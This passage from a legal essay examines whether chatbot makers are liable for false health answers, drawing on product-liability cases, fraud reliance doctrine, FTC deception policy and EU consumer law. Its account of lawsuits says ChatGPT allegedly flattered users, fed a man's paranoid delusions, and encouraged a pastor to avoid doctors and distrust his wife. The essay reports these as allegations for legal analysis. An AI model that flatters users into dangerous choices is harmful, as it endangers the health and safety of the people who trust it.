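Meta may not be able to use the publisher's defense from Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons. That publisher had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text, whereas a chatbot's answers come from the defendant's own system. Meta's staff had also read the sentence about crystals and judged it false, and Judge Sneed noted that a plaintiff who alleged intentional misrepresentation might have a stronger argument. He also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which several courts had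 treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. He suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be similar. A model that calculates doses seems rather like a chart, but chat about crystals is more like the contents of a book.

Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, had to decide how far this reasoning protects a chatbot. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies and Google after the suicide of her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, who had grown attached to a character on Character Technologies' app. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed such suits against media companies under the First Amendment, including some over suicides. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, makes the same argument.

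In May 2025, Conway let most of the claims continue. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also said she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", though the company could rely on its users' right to receive it. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning and no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

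Law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks the judge was plainly wrong about speech, because speech is stringing words together. He also calls the line between an app's defects and its ideas illusory, since nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

His second objection is a serious problem for the patient. The crystal answer is an idea expressed within the app, so under Conway's approach the patient would have to identify something other than the answer as the defect. He might blame training that rewards a model for agreeing with users, or the decision not to require accurate answers. But to prove either one was defective, he would have to point to the sentence about quartz, and the company would reply that he was really suing over its words.

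### What users have alleged

Several suits against OpenAI may test these questions, though their claims are so far only allegations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the teenager's parents sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit that November over the death of Zane Shamblin, aged 23. Another family blames ChatGPT's drug advice for a fatal overdose. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, OpenAI responded that the chatbot is no substitute for medical care and that the version involved is no longer available.

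In a December 2025 suit, the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman allege that ChatGPT fed the "paranoid delusions" of her son, a former tech worker who killed her and then himself (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*). If that is true, OpenAI can't use comparative fault as a defense to her claim, because she wasn't the one who believed the chatbot. OpenAI could still argue that the killing was too remote from anything ChatGPT wrote.

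The case closest to the crystal answer is that of Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, who sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. His lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) that he began asking ChatGPT about his health in 2024, and that it less often advised him to see a doctor as he came to rely on it. In June 2025 he grew so dizzy during a sermon that he had to stop. Paramedics told him he seemed stable. He then spent most of his time in a recliner, and ChatGPT allegedly praised this as the right way to recover.

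When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, it allegedly replied that he was choosing a "physiologically sound path to recovery". On 13 July, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him, hours after it had told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". According to the complaint, his doctors thought the clots had formed because he moved so little.

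Even if all of that is accurate, causation will be difficult to prove. Winters was too dizzy to walk safely and might have stayed in the recliner without any advice. According to the complaint, his doctors said smaller clots may have caused his earlier symptoms. If so, resting in the recliner can't have caused the first clots, but a hospital might have found them in June if he had gone. He may therefore have a stronger argument that ChatGPT kept him away from doctors than that it kept him in the recliner.

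OpenAI can also argue comparative fault. Winters's wife is a registered nurse, and he knew that other people wanted him to get help. His lawyers allege that the chatbot encouraged him to distrust that advice, telling him after his collapse that his wife's wish for him to enter rehabilitation was "pressure". OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

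None of the replies was absurd. Rest sounds like sensible advice for a dizzy man, and his lawyers plead that the dangers were "not open and obvious to ordinary consumers". A patient suing over a chatbot that recommended quartz could not make that claim about the answer itself. He would have to argue that the hidden danger was in the product, because ordinary users don't expect one that usually explains medicine correctly to present a useless remedy as standard treatment.

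## Credulous victims in fraud and consumer protection law

In a negligence case, a court considers credulous users indirectly, by asking what a careful company would have foreseen. Judges in fraud cases and advertising regulators have had to consider credulous people directly, because swindlers target them.

### The one-eyed horse

To win a fraud case in most American states, a victim has to show that the speaker said something false, knowing it was false or reckless about its truth. He also has to show that he relied on the statement and lost money as a result. His reliance must have been *justifiable*, meaning he was entitled to act on the statement, given his own knowledge and capacities.

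Goldberg, Sebok and Zipursky, in *The Place of Reliance in Fraud* (2006), illustrate the need for reliance with the case of an art dealer who allegedly lied to a couple about who had painted a picture. The wife's mother paid the $15,000 bill as an anniversary present. The mother lost her fraud claim because nobody had told her the lie, even though it had cost her the money. On their account, fraud wrongs people by corrupting their decisions, so a statement that nobody believes defrauds nobody. A defender of the excuse can accept this, since the dispute is about whether obvious falsity excuses a statement that someone does believe.

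The Second Restatement of Torts addresses credulous victims in three sections. Under section 540, a victim may rely on a statement of fact without investigating it. Section 541 denies recovery to someone who knows the statement is false or to whom its falsity is obvious. Under section 545A, a victim's ordinary carelessness, which would count against him in a negligence case, does not defeat a fraud claim, because fraud is an intentional wrong.

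In the Restatement's example, a man buys a horse that the seller calls sound. If the seller shows him the horse first and it has only one eye, he can't recover, because he could have seen the defect at a glance. But a flaw that any experienced horseman would spot may not be obvious to someone who knows nothing about horses.

Justice David Souter relied on these sections in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Field v. Mans* (1995). William and Norinne Field had sold land to a company that Philip Mans controlled, and Mans had personally guaranteed $187,500 of the price. A clause made the whole debt due if the company transferred the land without the Fields' consent. The company did so in October 1987. The next day Mans wrote to ask the Fields to waive the clause, without mentioning that the transfer had already happened.

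When Mans later went bankrupt, the Fields argued that he still owed them the money because he had deceived them. A bankruptcy judge ruled against them because a prudent person would have checked whether the land had changed hands. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that this standard was too strict, and sent the case back. Souter found that by 1978, 46 states had settled what kind of reliance a victim had to show. Five required reasonable reliance, five required only that the victim had in fact relied, and the other 36 used a standard in between, usually called justifiable reliance.

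"Naifs may recover," Souter wrote, but he added that the less reasonable the claimed reliance, the more doubtful it is that the person relied at all. The absurdity of the crystal answer would therefore be evidence against a patient who said he had believed it. He would need evidence such as a cancelled hospital appointment to persuade a court.

In California, Justice Roger Traynor (1941), in *Seeger v. Odell*, had already let an elderly couple's fraud suit go ahead. Their complaint said a lawyer had falsely told them that a sheriff had sold their land to pay a debt. Thinking the land was lost, they did not pay off their mortgage, and they joined in an oil lease that earned the other side more than $100,000. Public records would have exposed the lie, but the records were in another city and neither of them drove. Traynor allowed the suit because courts do not hold a victim to the standard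 of "a hypothetical, reasonable man".

But Traynor also accepted that nobody may rely on "preposterous" statements, and this exception is the best support for the excuse in fraud law. Whether it applies depends on who heard the statement, because Traynor asked whether the victim's conduct was manifestly unreasonable given his own intelligence and information. A newly diagnosed patient who knows nothing about cancer treatment might pass that test, but one whose oncologist has already booked his chemotherapy probably would not, because he has learned something that should make him suspicious. According to a treatise that Souter quoted, a victim must investigate from that point on.

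### How "justifiable" became "reasonable"

*Field v. Mans* interprets a federal bankruptcy statute, so state courts can take a different view of their own fraud law, and many have. Mark Gergen argues in *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit* (2018) that most American courts now treat justifiable reliance as if it meant reasonable reliance, and that they came to do so by accident.

Gergen begins with Albert Hyma, a history professor at the University of Michigan who believed that the Reverend Lillian Lee could speak with the dead. On the spirits' advice, Hyma kept his shares in a failing paint company and drilled for oil on his land. He also mortgaged his house to send money to a stranger who claimed to be in a Mexican prison. He sued Lee for $15,400. The trial judge dismissed the case because Hyma was an intelligent man who had acted "with his eyes open". The Michigan Supreme Court reinstated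 it in 1953, and Hyma eventually won $4,000. Gergen thinks a court today would almost certainly dismiss the case.

Under the older law, a victim had to prove that the speaker intended him to act on the falsehood. The victim's foolishness mattered only as evidence about that intention. A seller who calls a one-eyed horse sound probably means that it is sound apart from the eye and doesn't expect to fool anyone. But a victim could still win by showing that the speaker had knowingly exploited his credulity, as Hyma said Lee had done.

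Reformers disliked the rule because it let some cheats escape liability. Company officers who lied to sell bonds, for example, did not have to compensate people who bought the company's shares because of the same lies. The Second Restatement therefore required only that the speaker had "reason to expect" the victim to act. Once intention no longer mattered, judges needed another reason why foolish reliance should defeat a claim, and they began to treat such reliance as the victim's fault.

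Under the new test, a judge can dismiss a lawsuit before the plaintiffs can demand any documents. In 2011, twelve graduates sued the Thomas M. Cooley Law School, which had reported that about 80 per cent of its recent graduates had jobs without saying that this included part-time and non-legal work. The graduates alleged that fewer than a quarter had found full-time, permanent legal jobs. A federal judge dismissed the case at this early stage because he thought it unreasonable to choose a law school based on "two bare-bone statistics".

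Gergen himself sets out a respectable case for this stricter test. A speaker's intent and a listener's belief are both hard to prove, so lawyers can spend years searching records and still leave a judge to guess. Dismissing weak claims early saves that expense and spares honest speakers from having to work out how each listener might misread them. Most frauds that only a foolish person would fall for also take little to attempt and are easy to avoid. An economist would add that the victim's loss is the swindler's gain, so society as a whole loses little.

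Gergen replies that such frauds do the most harm to the old, the young, the uneducated and newcomers to a community, and that even a small child knows it is wrong to exploit someone's gullibility. He would bring back the requirement of intent and let victims seek evidence of intent before a judge decides whether they have enough to go to trial. He seems right about deliberate swindles. The economic argument is also much weaker for the crystal answer, because nobody else benefits when a patient loses months of life.

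### What the speaker must know

A fraud claim based on a chatbot's false answer would usually fail before a court considered the victim's credulity. Fraud requires a speaker who knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and few false answers have one. As in *Walters*, knowing that a model sometimes makes mistakes is not enough. The Restatement also covers a speaker who knows he lacks the basis he claims or implies for a statement. That loosely fits a chatbot that presents a guess as settled medicine, but a court would need to find that knowledge in a person at the company, and usually no one there has seen the answer.

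The crystal answer is unusual because Meta's staff had seen it and called it incorrect. But nobody at Meta wanted patients to treat themselves with quartz, so Gergen's reform would not help the patient. Meta would escape liability under the older rule because it did not intend him to act on the answer, and under the stricter modern test because his reliance was unreasonable. He would have a chance only in a court that followed the Second Restatement on both points, asking whether Meta had reason to expect somebody to act on the answer and whether this patient was justified in doing so.

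Even then, a fraud claim would mainly recover money, such as the price of the crystals. Goldberg and colleagues treat a falsehood that causes bodily injury as a different kind of wrong, for which the victim doesn't have to prove reliance as a separate element.

### Danish pastry and false cures

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main US law against deceptive business practices, can act against a practice that is likely to mislead people, even if no victim has sued and it can't name anyone who was misled.

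For much of the twentieth century, this protection extended to very credulous people. In 1937 the Supreme Court considered a case about salesmen who told customers that they would get an encyclopedia free and pay only for its updates. Judge Learned Hand had doubted that any buyer would be foolish enough to believe this. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a statement can deceive inexperienced people even if experienced ones find it obviously false. It wrote that "Laws are made to protect the trusting as well as the suspicious." In 1944 an appeals court upheld an FTC order against advertising that a Clairol dye coloured hair permanently, even though the judges could hardly believe that anyone expected the dye to colour hair that had not yet grown.

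Such a standard could make almost any claim deceptive, even an honest one, because somebody will misunderstand it. In 1963 the FTC gave the example of "Danish pastry", which a few people may think comes from Denmark. If their mistake made the name deceptive, bakers would have to drop a name that everybody else understands. The FTC concluded that an advertiser is not liable for misunderstandings among an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of the people it addresses.

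Twenty years later, the FTC (1983) made this its general approach in a policy statement addressed to a congressional committee. Under the statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something *material*, meaning likely to affect their choices or conduct regarding a product. The FTC presented this as a summary of its past decisions, but two commissioners dissented.

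Under this statement, an interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, and a practice that misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is deceptive. The statement gives no percentage, but in 1973 an appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement had misled 15 or even 10 per cent of buyers. The invented 1 per cent rate of belief in the earlier illustration would probably be too low for the FTC, but the 10 per cent rate might be enough if the FTC could show that those believers were being reasonable.

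The FTC generally doesn't pursue advertisers for obvious *puffery*, praise that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. But puffery is mostly opinion, and a seller may not use it to claim benefits that a product doesn't have. One company argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was only puffery. The FTC acknowledged that people use "miracle" loosely, but held that in an advertisement full of gross exaggerations, the phrase would make buyers more inclined to believe the rest. The crystal answer is further from puffery than the antenna claim was, because it is a factual claim about what doctors do.

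The most relevant rule is that when a company aims a practice at a particular audience, such as children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how it would affect a reasonable member of that audience. It notes that terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. In *Travel King* (1975), the FTC acted against travel companies that promoted trips to the Philippines for "psychic surgery", in which healers pretended to operate with their bare hands. It was no defence that most healthy people would have found the idea ridiculous. The FTC said in its complaint that the promotion could lead seriously ill people to give up conventional treatment, which in some cases would hasten their deaths.

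A cancer patient misled by the crystal answer is in a similar position to psychic surgery patients, but is more likely to know the claim is false, which helps the company. Psychic surgery offered hope to people whose doctors had little left to offer. The crystal answer is a claim about ordinary medical practice, which most people with stage 4 cancer soon hear about from their own doctors. A reasonable patient might therefore reject the answer, even though illness may make patients more hopeful than other readers. A frightened relative who looked up the disease on the evening of the diagnosis might still believe it.

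The FTC would also have to connect the answer to a product. Meta doesn't sell quartz, so the answer isn't an advertisement for it. But a company that offers a product implies that the product is fit for its purpose, and the FTC considers it deceptive not to disclose that the product is unfit. The FTC could argue that a chatbot whose maker knowingly accepts false medical answers is not fit for answering medical questions. A general notice about mistakes might not be enough of a defence, because the FTC warns in its statement that routine disclaimers may not correct a misleading impression.

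### Credulity in European law

The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices also starts from an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. According to its preamble, the average consumer test "is not a statistical test". Judges decide how such a person would typically react and don't have to count how many people a practice fooled.

Article 5(3), in the chapter headed *Unfair Commercial Practices*, makes an exception for people who are particularly vulnerable because of their "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a practice is likely to distort the economic behaviour of only a clearly identifiable group of such people, and the trader could reasonably foresee this, a court judges the practice from the perspective of the group's average member.

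Because of the word "only", a company that argues that no ordinary person would believe its claim is describing the situation the exception covers, so that argument alone is not a defense. According to *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC* (Ondrejová, 2025), what matters is the likely effect on vulnerable people and whether the trader could have expected it, even if the trader didn't mean to reach them.

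The exception has limits. Traders may still use common advertising exaggerations and statements "not meant to be taken literally". Ondrejová gives the example of a slogan telling people to eat apples, which even a vulnerable consumer would not take as a promise that he need never see a doctor. But she points out that someone with a mental disability may not be able to tell where exaggeration ends, so the reason for the vulnerability matters. She also thinks the foreseeability requirement protects a trader whose honest practice misleads somebody extremely naive. These limits would not excuse the crystal answer, which a chatbot gives as a literal reply to a question.

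Defining the group is a harder problem. If it consists of cancer patients, its average member may well know about chemotherapy and reject the answer. The average believer in healing crystals is much more likely to accept it, but a court might doubt that such believers are a clearly identifiable group. Defining the group as everyone who would believe the claim would make the test circular, since any false claim would then mislead the average member.

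The directive also covers only practices directly related to consumers' decisions about products, so it fits poorly when a patient stays away from a public hospital. It would apply much more easily if the chatbot linked to a shop that sold quartz. The directive lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely claiming that a product can cure illness. A seller of healing crystals therefore couldn't avoid liability by arguing that no sensible person believes in them.

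### Whether a chatbot targets anyone

A general-purpose chatbot doesn't seem to target any particular group. Its maker offers it to students, programmers and cooks as well as to the sick, while the companies in *Travel King* sought out people desperate for a cure. On this view, the FTC should judge the crystal answer by its effect on reasonable users in general.

That would be a fair way to judge an advertisement for the chatbot, but the chatbot's answers are each written for one person. Suppose a woman writes that she has stage 4 colon cancer and asks how doctors treat it. The software composes its reply using what she has just said about herself, so the reply is targeted more precisely than any billboard. If she has also mentioned that she trusts crystals more than hospitals, and the model tends to agree with its users, its answer may exploit that trust without anyone having planned it.

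A company can object that nobody there read her message, and fraud law probably requires that someone did. The objection is weaker in consumer law, because neither the FTC's statement nor Article 5(3) requires intent to deceive. The FTC says that whether a group counts as a special audience depends on the facts of each case. A regulator could look at all the conversations in which users disclose a serious illness and ask how the chatbot's answers would affect a reasonable person in that situation.

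This approach would cover only what users have chosen to reveal, so a company would not have to guess who is vulnerable from their spelling or the time of night. A confused user who says nothing about his condition would have to depend on Article 5(3) or the general standard instead.

### What regulators have done about chatbots

Regulators' cases have mostly concerned what companies say about their chatbots. In February 2025 the FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The company had never tested whether the service's output was as good as a human lawyer's work. The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

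In August 2025, after Reuters had reported on Meta's content standards, the attorney general of Texas began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively presented their chatbots as mental health tools, including to children. The following month the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, but it did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

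The case that came closest to dealing with false answers was in Italy. In June 2025 the country's competition authority, which also enforces the EU rules on unfair practices, opened an investigation into the Chinese company DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot could invent information. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. The authority was concerned with what users knew about the product in general, and did not have to decide whether any particular answer was believable.

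The same approach might work against a company that knowingly accepted the crystal answer. A regulator could compare what the company told the public about its health answers with what it told its contractors to let through, and would not need to find a patient who believed the answer.
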